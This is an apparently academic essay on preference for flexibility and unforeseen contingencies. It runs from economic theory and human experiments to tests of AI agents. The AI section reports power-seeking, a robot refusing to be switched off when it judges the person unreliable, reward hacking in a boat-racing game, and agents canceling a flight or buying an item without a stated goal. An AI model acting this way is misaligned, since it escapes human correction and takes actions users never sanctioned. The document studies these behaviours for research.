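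Minardi and Savochkin suggest that the investor thinks only in terms of strong and weak demand, and takes low profit as a sign of weak demand. In their model, the agent sorts the observer's states into groups and, after any news, keeps or drops each group as a whole. It may therefore drop a state that is still possible, as this investor does with expansion, or keep one that the news has ruled out. If the investor takes high profit as a sign of strong demand, they will still pay for the $3 option after a high-profit report, even though that report rules out a $4 dividend. An observer can uniquely identify the agent's groups from such choices.

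This investor is missing something different from Cara. The investor knows that profit may be low and that the dividend may be $4, but doesn't see how both could happen together. Minardi and Savochkin point out that their agent can't be unaware of individual states or events, because it ranks options after learning of any event. At most, it is unaware of a connection between things it knows about. It may even be aware of the connection, since people may choose a simpler view to save effort.

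The same model can produce confirmation bias. In one example, a person gives a favored hypothesis a 60 percent probability and keeps it there after evidence that should lower it to 37.5 percent. An observer who sees only such errors can't tell whether the person has missed a connection or resists unwelcome evidence.

### Asking makes the agent aware

These tests all have a problem that Piermont avoids by having people write their own plans. Someone asked to choose between phones x and y must be aware of both when answering.

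A buyer's choice among Schipper's contracts reveals unawareness only if the buyer misses the clauses that distinguish the contracts. But a buyer who doesn't read the fine print may be indifferent among the contracts even if they have worried about lawsuits. The test works only if the buyer would notice the clauses if they had lawsuits in mind, and would miss them otherwise.

An observer can use this effect by mentioning a possibility, but only once with each person. Ahn and Ergin consider two ways around this. The observer can show one person increasingly detailed descriptions, or show different descriptions to different people and assume that they would otherwise choose alike. Minardi and Savochkin have to assume that news doesn't improve the agent's understanding. A report attributing low profit to the cost of expansion would violate this assumption, because it would show the investor the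 missing connection.

All three tests require an observer who knows something the agent may not (the lawsuit, the operation, or the link between expansion and low profit). Piermont objects to this requirement in the models of Minardi and Savochkin and of Kochov. The results depend on the observer's own view of the world unless the observer fully understands the options, and even then the observer can't learn anything about agents who are aware of more than the observer is. Minardi and Savochkin explicitly exclude agents with a more detailed view than the observer's.

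Ahn and Sarver's observer doesn't need to know about the medicine. Offering Cara salad doesn't alert her to the medicine, and her later orders show that she overlooked a taste even if nobody knows the cause. But the method works only for dishes she already knows, because asking her to rank a menu with an unfamiliar dish would introduce her to it.

One bowl of metallic soup will also make Cara aware that she might want salad. She will probably then start paying to keep it on the menu, so her ranking of menus will change before the observer has seen enough dinners to estimate how often she wants salad. Ahn and Sarver think this problem affects any attempt to infer unforeseen contingencies from choices. An observer could instead watch one dinner each for many people who had placed no value on having salad available. If 30 percent of them ordered it, the observer would know that some had failed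 to foresee wanting it, but not whether each person had a 30 percent chance of disliking the soup or 30 percent of them were certain to dislike it.

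## Why else do people want more options or fewer, and what do experiments show?

Ana and Dev pay to keep both dishes available because they know their tastes will vary. People also have motives for wanting more or fewer options that have little to do with future tastes. Because of these motives, a longer menu can appeal to people who expect no surprises, and people who do expect surprises can still prefer a shorter one.

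### Wanting to choose, and hating to lose a choice

Some people like to make decisions themselves. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured this preference in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants could keep control of a project or hand it to someone else, and they stated the least effort they would require from that person to do so. At that level of effort, they considered keeping control and giving it up equally good, and each option amounted to a lottery over money. Later they put a price on the same two lotteries with no decision attached. Most valued the lottery without control more highly, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

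Someone who enjoys deciding would demand payment for committing to any plan, just as Hal does. An observer could distinguish this person from Hal by offering a plan that takes effect one minute before the choice is due. Hal would accept almost any payment, however small, because he doesn't expect to discover a new phone in that minute, but the other person would still want to be paid for giving up the decision.

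Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely found another motive in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004). Their participants earned money by clicking inside rooms on a computer screen. In some versions of the game, the door to a neglected room shrank and eventually vanished. Players then wasted clicks to keep doors open, even when they knew what each room paid. Shin and Ariely attribute this to a dislike of loss rather than a desire for flexibility. If they are right, people should pay more to keep an option than to acquire the same one. Someone who wants the option only as protection against surprises should value it equally in both cases.

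### Temptation

People may also want fewer options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows that a hamburger will be tempting at noon. This person values a menu by

V(x) = max [u(z) + v(z)] − max v(z), where both maxima are over options z in x.

The function u measures how good a meal is when it is the only option, and v measures how tempting it is. In the terms used for menus of lotteries, u + v is the only positive state and v the only negative one. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, while the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the menu has both, the person eats the vegetarian meal, but the self-control needed to resist the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. If the hamburger's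 v rises to 8, the person gives in and eats it, and the menu is worth only 4.

An observer can recognize self-control from the first of these rankings, in which the longer menu falls strictly between the two single meals. If the person expects to give in, the longer menu is only as good as the hamburger alone. It never ranks above both meals in either case, because Gul and Pesendorfer assume Set Betweenness, which requires the union of any two menus to rank between them. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that this condition excludes some plausible kinds of temptation.

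It also excludes anyone who values flexibility, although the same person may well both anticipate temptation and be unsure what will be best. Stovall (2013) models such a person in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*. For example, a diner might expect having cake on the menu to raise her welfare by 2 on average, because of the evenings when it would be a good choice, but expect resisting it on the other evenings to lower her welfare by 2 on average. She would pay nothing to add the cake. On this evidence she looks like Cara, even though she has thought about the cake a great deal.

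### Regret and the cost of thinking

Regret can hide a taste for flexibility in a similar way. In *Anticipating Regret* (2008), Sarver describes a person who must pick an option before learning which one is best, and who will mind having picked the wrong one. The person values a menu by

V(x) = max Σ μ(s) [U(z, s) − K R(z, s)], where the maximum is over options z in x and the sum is over states s.

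Here R(z, s) is how much better the best option on the menu would have been in state s than the one chosen, and K measures how much this hurts. Suppose Ana has to order before she knows whether the evening will be cold, and K is 1. Committing to soup is still worth 5 to her and committing to salad 4. If both are on the menu, she orders soup. Salad would have been better by 4 on a warm evening, and half of evenings are warm, so she loses 2 on average and the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

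When Ana could order after seeing the weather, the same menu was worth 7. Sarver's formula always equals (1 + K) times the value of the best single option, minus K times what the menu would be worth if the person could choose after learning the state. For Ana this is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. So if the best single option stays the same, adding options that would help someone who learns the state in time makes the menu worth less to someone who learns it too late. Ben would avoid the longer menu if he expected to discover a problem with the soup only after ordering and cared enough about regret.

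Ana now ranks {soup} above {salad} and {salad} above {soup, salad}. Gul and Pesendorfer's model rules out this order, although they mention that temptation could produce it if each extra option added to the strain. An observer could distinguish regret from temptation by making sure that Ana never learns what the other dish would have been worth. She would then have no cause for regret, but any temptation would be as strong as before.

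Thinking also takes effort. In *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (2010), Ergin and Sarver model an agent who decides whether to make that effort to work out its tastes before choosing. Suppose a dinner guest gets 5 from a restaurant's menu if she orders without thought, and 7, less 1 for the effort, if she first works out which dish suits her. She will think, and the menu is worth 6 to her. If the effort took away 3 instead, she would order without thought. The menu would then be worth no more to her than its best single dish, and she would show no preference for flexibility despite being unsure what she likes.

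This model is also a problem for tests based on contingent plans. Suppose a coin will decide which of two such restaurants the guest goes to, and thinking about either menu lowers her payoff by 1. If she can wait for the coin, she thinks about one menu and gets 6. If she must place both orders today, thinking about both gives 7 − 2 = 5, and thinking about one or neither also gives 5. She would give up as much as 1 to decide later, even though she expects no surprise at either restaurant. Ergin and Sarver call this aversion to contingent planning, and it violates the independence axiom. To test whether thinking explains a refusal to commit, an experimenter could flip the coin before she orders and tell her the result. This guest would then have no reason to delay, whereas a guest who suspected there were dishes she had never heard of would still want to wait.

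Ergin and Sarver's agent never objects to extra options, because it can always ignore them. *The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva 2013) considers people who do object. They value a menu by its contents minus the effort of the thinking they expect to do, so a longer menu can be worse. If a trusted friend marks the best bottle on a long wine list, someone who avoided the list because of the thinking should now welcome it, but someone trying to drink less would not.

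### Workers who pay for a second target

Dean and McNeill (2014) ran the first test of how people's rankings of menus match their choices from them, reported in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers for up to 15 minutes per session. A Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a High contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a Flex contract offered both targets.

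Each worker first worked one session under each of the three contracts, in random order. The worker then made a series of choices between pairs of contracts, with a few cents added to one of the two. These choices showed how much money the worker would give up to have one contract instead of another. One choice, drawn at random, determined the contract for a fourth session.

Of the 239 workers, 124 passed Dean and McNeill's attention checks. The others failed, for example by turning down an extra $0.50 in favor of a contract that could never make up the difference.

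| How the worker ranked the contracts | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flex strictly above both Low and High | 43 | 35% |
| Only one of the two targets mattered | 40 | 32% |
| Indifferent among all three | 23 | 19% |
| Low or High strictly above Flex | 7 | 6% |
| Inconsistent | 11 | 9% |

If workers had picked a consistent ranking at random, only 17 percent would have been in the first row. Dean and McNeill also asked about contracts with low targets of 15, 10 and 5 sums. In all, 48 percent of the workers strictly preferred flexibility for at least one of the four low targets. Including the inattentive workers raises the share in the first row from 35 to 43 percent, so the strict screening doesn't explain this result.

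Dean and McNeill then compared willingness to pay for a target with its use in the session that everyone had worked under Flex.

| | Did the 20 sums | Did the 50 sums |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who would pay to have that target added | 37% | 77% |
| Workers who would not | 9% | 42% |

This roughly matches what Ahn and Sarver's first axiom requires, since people used the options they valued. It also suggests that workers weren't paying for the low target just to enjoy having two targets, because they would then have had no reason to use it four times as often as everyone else.

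The match in the other direction was nearly as good. Of the workers who stopped at 20 sums under Flex, 83 percent would pay to have that target, or 96 percent if we exclude workers who were indifferent among all three contracts. For the 50-sum target, the figures are 71 and 83 percent.

The second experiment deliberately made the workers uncertain. The high target now required either 30 or 70 sums, with equal probability, and workers would learn which just before starting. Of the 61 workers who passed the checks, 41 percent strictly preferred flexibility, compared with 23 percent when they knew the target would be 30 and 16 percent when they knew it would be 70. Fully described uncertainty, with stated odds, was therefore enough to produce much of the behavior that Kreps proposed as a sign of unforeseen contingencies.

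The cause of the preference in the first experiment is less clear. Dean and McNeill favor the explanation that workers were unsure how they would weigh effort against money. They also considered whether workers feared running out of time, but those who had at some point been too slow to finish 50 sums wanted flexibility less often than the rest (17 percent against 39 percent). As with Dev and Ben, the data do not distinguish a worker who knows that his energy varies from one who has a vague sense that something may interrupt him.

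The order of events also makes the experiment poorly suited to finding someone like Cara. Workers used the Flex contract before they ranked the contracts, so any surprises had already happened. Seventeen percent had done 50 sums under Flex and were not indifferent among the contracts, yet would not pay to have the high target added. Overlooking a state would break the pattern in the same way, but these workers can hardly have overlooked a target they had just used. Some may have valued it at less than a cent, the smallest amount the experiment could detect.

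Each worker also supplied only one choice from the Flex contract, so Dean and McNeill had to pool workers with similar rankings, and some of the variation may be noise. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) asked why people so often prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. About 75 percent of the observations fit choices that vary at random, and fewer than 15 percent fit a real taste for mixing. The small share that fits a taste for mixing gives some support to Dekel and colleagues' assumption that the chance to randomize is worth nothing. But with so many observations fitting random choice, a person who chooses differently the second time may not have changed tastes.

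### A story during a dull task

Few of Dean and McNeill's workers wanted fewer options, perhaps because doing sums offers little temptation. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, set out to create a temptation. At the start of each session, participants wrote down something incredible or strange that had happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Participants then had to watch a number that changed every second for about 45 minutes and report it at five random moments, for $2 each time. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five reports.

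The 120 participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and deciding during the task.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No story, decide later, story | 43 | 36% |
| Decide later strictly first | 41 | 34% |
| No story tied with decide later, then story | 11 | 9% |
| No story, story, decide later | 8 | 7% |
| Any other | 17 | 14% |

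The first row is Gul and Pesendorfer's pattern for self-control. People who expect to give in some of the time might also produce it, because a gamble between resisting and reading also falls between the two certain outcomes. To distinguish these explanations, Toussaert needed to know what participants expected to do. Paying people for correct predictions about themselves would give them a reason to act as predicted, so she paid them $2 for correctly guessing the choice of another participant who had submitted the same ranking. Almost everyone in the first row predicted that they would resist.

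They were right. Half of the time, participants had to decide during the task whether to read the story, however they had ranked the options, so Toussaert could observe people facing a temptation they had asked to avoid. Only one participant from the first row read the story, compared with more than 20 percent of the others. In a second round of questions, 25 of the 43 gave up some money or accepted extra minutes of the task to have the story removed.

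Almost as many participants wanted to decide later, and 22 of these 41 would pay to do so. One explained, "I was undecided so I ranked to make my decision later". This participant did not know what the story said but knew that it existed and what reading it would cost, so this is ordinary uncertainty again. Preferences for flexibility and commitment were about equally common in the experiment, so an observer who measured only the average demand for an extra option could have missed both.

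Temptation changes with circumstances, so an observer can't measure it once and subtract it. In five studies, Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured how much people would pay to avoid temptation. The amounts appeared to depend on incentives, exposure to stress and how much the intensity of the temptation varied.

In the experiment in *Information and Temptation* (2023), almost half of the participants had strict menu preferences implying that they were tempted by information they did not want. Such temptation makes it harder to detect unawareness by mentioning a possibility and watching for a reaction. Someone who changes plans after hearing about a side effect may never have thought of it, or may have been avoiding the subject.

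### Surprises in the laboratory

Other experimenters have tried to create unawareness by hiding some possible outcomes. In *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015) had 508 participants in Maastricht choose 32 times between a lottery and a sure amount of money. The first 16 choices used the same lottery, in which participants could lose €20, lose €1, or win a Twix bar, €6, €8, €10 or €14. One group saw all the outcomes and their probabilities, and another saw only the outcomes. A third group saw only the four positive amounts at first and discovered the other outcomes by drawing them or when the experimenters revealed them. The loss of €20, which had a probability of one in a thousand, appeared on everyone's screen by the sixteenth choice.

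The last 16 choices involved new lotteries with two results each, and everyone saw all the results and odds. On average, participants who had known everything in the earlier choices chose the lottery 9.6 times, those who had not known the odds 9.2 times, and those who had faced hidden results 8.9 times. The averages are close because the groups differed mainly in how they responded to risk. People who had faced unknown odds gave a lottery's standard deviation about 50 percent more weight than people who had known everything, and those who had faced hidden results gave it about 90 percent more. When another version replaced the hidden loss of €20 with a gain of €20, the order of the groups stayed the same. Both pleasant and unpleasant surprises seem to have made people cautious.

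All of these participants knew that the experimenters were hiding something, so they resemble Hal more than Cara. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, also wanted to study people who suspected nothing. If an ordinary lottery leaves out a payment, the listed probabilities add up to less than 1, and participants can tell that something is missing. Ma and Schipper therefore described only relative likelihoods, such as "2 times as likely as" another payment, which look complete even when some payments are left out.

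Their 437 participants in California made 16 choices between a lottery and sure amounts, then 16 with a different lottery, then 16 with the first lottery again. Only the middle part differed among the five groups:

- The control group saw all five payments and their relative likelihoods.
- A second group saw all five payments but not the relative likelihoods of two of them.
- A third group saw three payments and a column of question marks for each hidden one, so they knew that there were two more.
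- A fourth group knew that some payments were hidden but not how many.
- The last group saw three payments and heard nothing about any others.

The hidden payments were $0 and $8, which together came up in about a third of draws. When one appeared, the screen displayed the message "Surprise! The lottery has actually another possible payment". When participants returned to the first lottery, none of the groups that had faced hidden payments valued it significantly differently from the control group. The only significant difference in Ma and Schipper's regressions came from unknown likelihoods, and only among people whose choices were consistent in both the first and last parts.

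Ma and Schipper suggest a reason for the effect that Mengel and colleagues found. Participants in Maastricht went from a lottery with seven results to lotteries with two, so those who had already met hidden results might have suspected that the later lotteries had them too. Mengel and colleagues had told everyone that the later lotteries were complete, but people who had just seen three hidden results revealed may not have been easily reassured. If this explanation is right, these participants were more cautious because they still suspected hidden results, not because their attitude to risk had changed. Ma and Schipper stress that their own result is preliminary, because it rests on one lottery and on surprises far milder than a war or a financial crisis.

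### What people expect after a surprise

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) measured beliefs directly in *Reverse Bayesianism*. The title refers to Karni and Vierø's rule for updating beliefs after learning of a possibility one hadn't considered. Under this rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so their relative likelihoods don't change.

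In the first experiment, 344 participants in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then added 15 balls of a new kind from a second urn. The new balls were worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. The true chances of the old prizes fell from 40 and 60 percent to 32 and 48 percent, still a ratio of two to three. Participants lowered both estimates and, on average, kept their ratio nearly constant.

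In half of the design, participants were told that the first urn held only two prizes. In the other half, they were warned that new balls might be added at any time. Even with the warning, 182 of 193 participants gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 100 percent, leaving no room for anything new. But participants who had received the warning set selling prices of about 135 to 138 tokens, compared with about 110 for the others.

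Becker and colleagues interpret the higher price as hope about the unknown, but caution that asking people for selling prices tends to favor uncertain prospects. For detecting unforeseen contingencies, the gap between selling prices and stated probabilities matters more than its cause. An observer relying on stated probabilities would have concluded that almost nobody expected a new prize. The higher price suggests that the warning had some effect, but we can't tell from the price alone what that effect was.

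In a second experiment, 174 participants in England drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After each draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of colors they had not yet seen. Their estimates started high and fell as they drew more, but about a third of participants still expected an unseen color after the last draw. The participants in England may have been more open to surprises than those in Germany because they had no information about the possible colors. The question also mentioned unseen colors this time, which may have contributed.

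Seeing more surprises did not make participants more suspicious in general. Within an urn, each new color usually lowered the number of marbles they set aside for colors still to come. Participants whose first urn had four colors expected no more surprises from later urns than those whose first urn had two. This fits poorly with the lasting caution in Maastricht, although participants there had money at risk in the hidden results, while participants here were only guessing colors.

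The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a case in which participants thought that the whole process might have changed. They eventually gave up their earlier view and formed a completely different one. Someone who has gone through such a change has little reason to trust a plan made before it, even one that covered every possibility known at the time.

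### Paying to wait when a full plan is on offer

None of these experiments makes the comparison in Piermont's test, between what people will pay to decide later and the best contingent plan they could write. None offers menus while also hiding outcomes or options. Dean and McNeill's random contracts come closest to the test. If workers had been allowed to write their own plans, one who would do 30 sums for $0.40 but not 70 could have written "the high target if it is 30, otherwise the low one" and would not have needed the Flex contract. But workers could choose only among ready-made contracts, so nobody knows how many would have accepted such a plan.

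An experiment could easily combine the existing designs. Workers would say today which contract they will work under tomorrow, and could write any plan they like. One group would see every contract that will be available. A second would see only some of them and learn that others will appear. A third would see the same contracts as the second but not be told about the others. Each worker would then name a price for committing to the plan. According to Piermont's theory, workers in the first and third groups should ask for little, and those in the second should ask for more if they think a hidden contract could be better than the ones they know. A love of choosing, a reluctance to give up options or a dislike of planning would raise the price in every group, so the difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of suspecting that a contract is missing.

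## Can the same tests be applied to AI agents?

AI researchers have their own theories of why an agent might keep its options open. Two of these theories calculate the value of open options in the same way as Kreps's formula, although the agents they describe have overlooked nothing.

### Power as the value of a menu

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between situations and collects a reward in each one. A reward function r lists these rewards. Each way of behaving from situation s determines how much time the agent will spend in every situation, with later time counting for less. If F(s) is the set of these time profiles, the average best value of s is

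E[max f · r], where the maximum is over profiles f in F(s) and the average is over reward functions r.

Power is this average after subtracting the reward for s itself, which the agent collects whatever it does, and rescaling.

Here F(s) is the menu, and each reward function is a hidden state. The entries of every time profile sum to the same total, so they can be rescaled into probabilities. A profile is then a lottery over situations, and f · r is its expected utility. The formula is therefore a special case of the additive formula for menus of lotteries.

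Suppose one door leads to a single room, and another leads to a hall from which the agent can enter either of two rooms and stay there. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the first door gives the agent a power of 1/2. The second gives it 2/3, the average value of the higher of two random draws.

The uncertainty in this average is the observer's. Turner and colleagues describe the distribution over rewards as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". The agent has one reward function and knows which room it likes best, so it would give up no reward to keep the others available. Most such agents still choose the second door, because their favorite room is behind it two times out of three. An agent that already knows which room it wants can therefore look as if it were keeping its options open.

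### Leaving the decision to a person

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. With a rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

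But people make mistakes. If this person decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth q − 0.4, and the robot should act at once when q is below 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A robot may therefore refuse to wait because it assigns a low probability to the person deciding correctly.

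Like Dev, the diner who foresees both of his moods, the robot can list both possible values and their probabilities, and it expects the person to settle which one is true. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. A robot that has overlooked a side effect, and is therefore sure its action is good, is more like Cara and sees nothing to gain by waiting.

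### Designers who can't think of everything

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses contingencies that the designer of an AI system, rather than the system itself, fails to foresee. It compares the system's reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

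A designer may also leave gaps on purpose, because filling them takes too much work or because the designer plans to revise the rewards after learning more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer might delay releasing a system for the second reason. Like Dev, such a designer may know exactly what there is to learn. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) considers complete contracts infeasible for AI systems, but says the consequences for language models have not been explored enough.

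A designer could also build suspicion into the agent. The introspectively unaware agent of Halpern and colleagues values an action a by

ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value according to the models it knows),

where v* is the value it assigns to unknown outcomes and ξ(a) is the weight it gives them. If the known models value an action at 5, v* is −10 and ξ(a) is 0.1, the action is worth only 3.5. The agent would then prefer a familiar alternative worth 4. An observer who could read ξ and v* from the agent's code wouldn't need a test. Language models contain no such explicit terms, so researchers have to study what they do.

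### What language models do when they can wait

No experiment seems to have asked language models to rank menus and then choose from them, but several experiments have let models check, ask or hold back before committing to a choice.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could pick a box at once or first check boxes one at a time, but each check shrank the prize by a stated fraction. If the boxes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, checking is worthwhile when each check shrinks the prize by a fifth, but not when it shrinks it by two fifths. The model followed the best strategy in 94 percent of cases when it was given the probabilities and could reason before answering. It did so in only 23 percent of cases without the probabilities, which are needed to work out the best strategy.

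In the other tasks, the model showed habits. With its reasoning switched off, it looked up information for 97.7 percent of factual questions, almost regardless of the cost. After training on a task that involved reading files, it always ran a test before its first attempt, even when testing was relatively expensive. An observer could easily mistake this for caution about the unknown.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, studied the opposite case, in which looking removes an option. Models read short stories in which they could travel back in time once to fix something. In one, a dance troupe has probably left its dragon head behind, and the model can go back and load it onto the van. Under one rule, whatever the model has read stays true. A photo taken after the van left has a 70 percent chance of showing the head still in the hall. If the model sees it there, it can no longer load the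 head and will fail, so deciding to look lowers its chance of success from 100 to 30 percent. Under another rule, reading does no harm.

The table shows how often five models read the harmful record, across 30 such stories.

| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading fixes the past | Reading fixes the past, and a note on each record says what it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
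| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% |

A vaguer warning under every record, that reading it could make some changes impossible, worked about as well. It reduced the rates to 3 percent for Haiku, 6 percent for Luna and 1 percent for Sonnet. The warning added nothing to the rule the models had already read, yet it changed their choices. By Dekel and colleagues' test, this means the three models had overlooked something.

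One of Haiku's replies suggests another explanation. In one story, Haiku correctly calculated that traveling at once would succeed with probability 0.6, and noted that reading a certain photo might make success impossible. It then chose to read the photo first, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Haiku had thought of the problem but never compared the two probabilities. A reminder can therefore change the choices of a model that has foreseen everything, just as a more detailed list changed the answers of Ahn and Ergin's car mechanics.

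Models also often commit when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, such as a missing fact or a contradictory instruction. An agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Across 17 models available by May 2026, the average success rate was 80.6 percent when the agent should act and 59.1 percent when it should hold back. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

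An agent that values keeping its options open should hold back more often when a mistake would change something in the world. These models held back correctly in 58.5 percent of such tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for information. But few of their failures seem to come from unawareness. When the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had seen it before 74 percent of the failures. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure by a shopping agent whose instructions researchers had blanked out. The agent noted that its goal was not stated, guessed it from its last click, and bought a curtain.

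Asking questions is no clearer a sign that an agent suspects it has missed something. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents asked the user a question only when the expected benefit exceeded the burden on the user, which raised their scores by up to 1.36 points when that burden was high. The agents calculate the benefit from possibilities they can list, so they will ask without suspecting that the list is incomplete. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that agents which treat all ignorance as uncertainty about known variables will keep acting when something falls outside their model of the world, because nothing signals that they should stop.

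Results from people may not carry over to models. In an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, sellers could pay to adapt a product to one buyer before settling the price. An option contract that the parties could renegotiate raised investment from 41.5 to 67.2 percent. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that such a contract did not protect investment when the parties were LLM agents.

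### Are the choices stable enough to test?

Kreps's axioms apply to an agent with a consistent ranking of menus. The nearest evidence is about how models choose among single options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

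No model preferred an investment that was worse in both respects. Their choices were mostly transitive, with scores from 0.857 to 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another on the menu changed how strongly they favored one of the original two over the other, and scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. In Ahn and Sarver's theory, an option that is never best shouldn't affect the later choice. Newer models that reason before answering may do better.

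*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a stricter test of transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model violated this condition on every dataset, even after the researchers controlled for the wording and order of the options. A single ranking with random errors can't explain the violations.

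*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) suggests that several rankings might describe a model's choices, and points out that variable choices are not in themselves irrational. Ahn and Sarver represent a diner's changing tastes similarly, as a set of rankings from which one is drawn at random. It is not yet known whether a model anticipates this variation when it ranks menus. If it does, it should value flexibility, and if it doesn't, it will violate Ahn and Sarver's second axiom, as Cara did.

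Prices may be harder to obtain than rankings. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, free time and other matters that might concern an AI, and varied how much was at stake. In 26 of 48 combinations of model and topic, they found no sign that the model was trading one thing off against the other, and they found a coherent preference in only five. If a model's choices don't depend on the size of the stakes, they can't yield a meaningful price for giving up its options.

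Instructions can make a model's choices more orderly, but then the order may come from the instructions. For example, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether models satisfy the independence axiom after telling them to maximize money.

A model's choices may also fail to reflect what it represents internally. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that language-model agents can represent the value of future actions without reliably using it to decide. An agent might similarly represent the value of waiting and still commit to an option. Researchers can at least look for such values inside a model, which they can't do with a person choosing between menus.

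### A proposal for testing language models

The following proposed design adapts Piermont's test of whether an agent will pay to decide later even when it can write its own plan. Language models have one clear advantage over people as subjects, which is that a researcher can give the same model every version of the test, each in a new session with no record of the earlier ones.

Suppose a model must process a file that is equally likely to be a table or a scanned page. Tool A scores 80 points on tables and 20 on scans, while tool B scores 30 on tables and 70 on scans. The model is told to earn as many points as possible. Before seeing the file, it writes a plan and names the smallest number of points it would accept to commit to that plan. A random draw then selects one of two outcomes, as in Piermont's procedure. Either the model receives points and an ordinary program carries out the plan,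 or the model sees the file and chooses a tool itself.

The plan "A for tables, B for scans" earns 75 points on average, the same as the model could earn by waiting, so a model that considers only these tools should request nothing. Suppose instead that it assigns a one-in-four chance to a better tool appearing and scoring 100 on either kind of file. Waiting is then worth 81.25 points, and the model should request the 6.25-point difference.

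| What the model hears about other tools | Price if it expects no unannounced tools |
|---|---|
| There are none | 0 |
| An unnamed tool may appear, and could be better | 6.25, if it judges the chances as above |
| Nothing | 0 |
| One more tool will appear, but it never scores above 10 | 0 |

The researchers should invent the tools, since a model may have read about any real one. They should also forbid plans that mention the type of file, to check that the model can set prices at all. Either tool alone earns 50 points on average, so under this restriction the model should ask for 25 points.

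A trained habit of deferring could raise the price in every row. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. Subtracting the price in the first row would remove the habit's effect if it were constant, but it may depend on the situation. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), models told to let users decide how to combine their preferences often asked the users to choose a method, but usually made a recommendation when both users had the same favorite. The useless tool in the last row tests whether any mention of a further tool makes the model defer.

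The prompt may also reveal the possibility that the model is supposed to suspect. In one test from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the prompt states that the facts provided are insufficient and that the model must ask questions. *The Severance Problem* (2026) proposes giving a model a list of the kinds of things it doesn't know about a user, so that it will look for them. Such a list may make the model a better assistant, but it would ruin this test. A high price in the second row shows only that the model responds to a warning. A higher price in the third row than in the first would be better evidence of suspicion, because there the model has heard nothing about other tools. The researchers could also introduce new tools without warning in earlier rounds of the same session and see whether the price rises.

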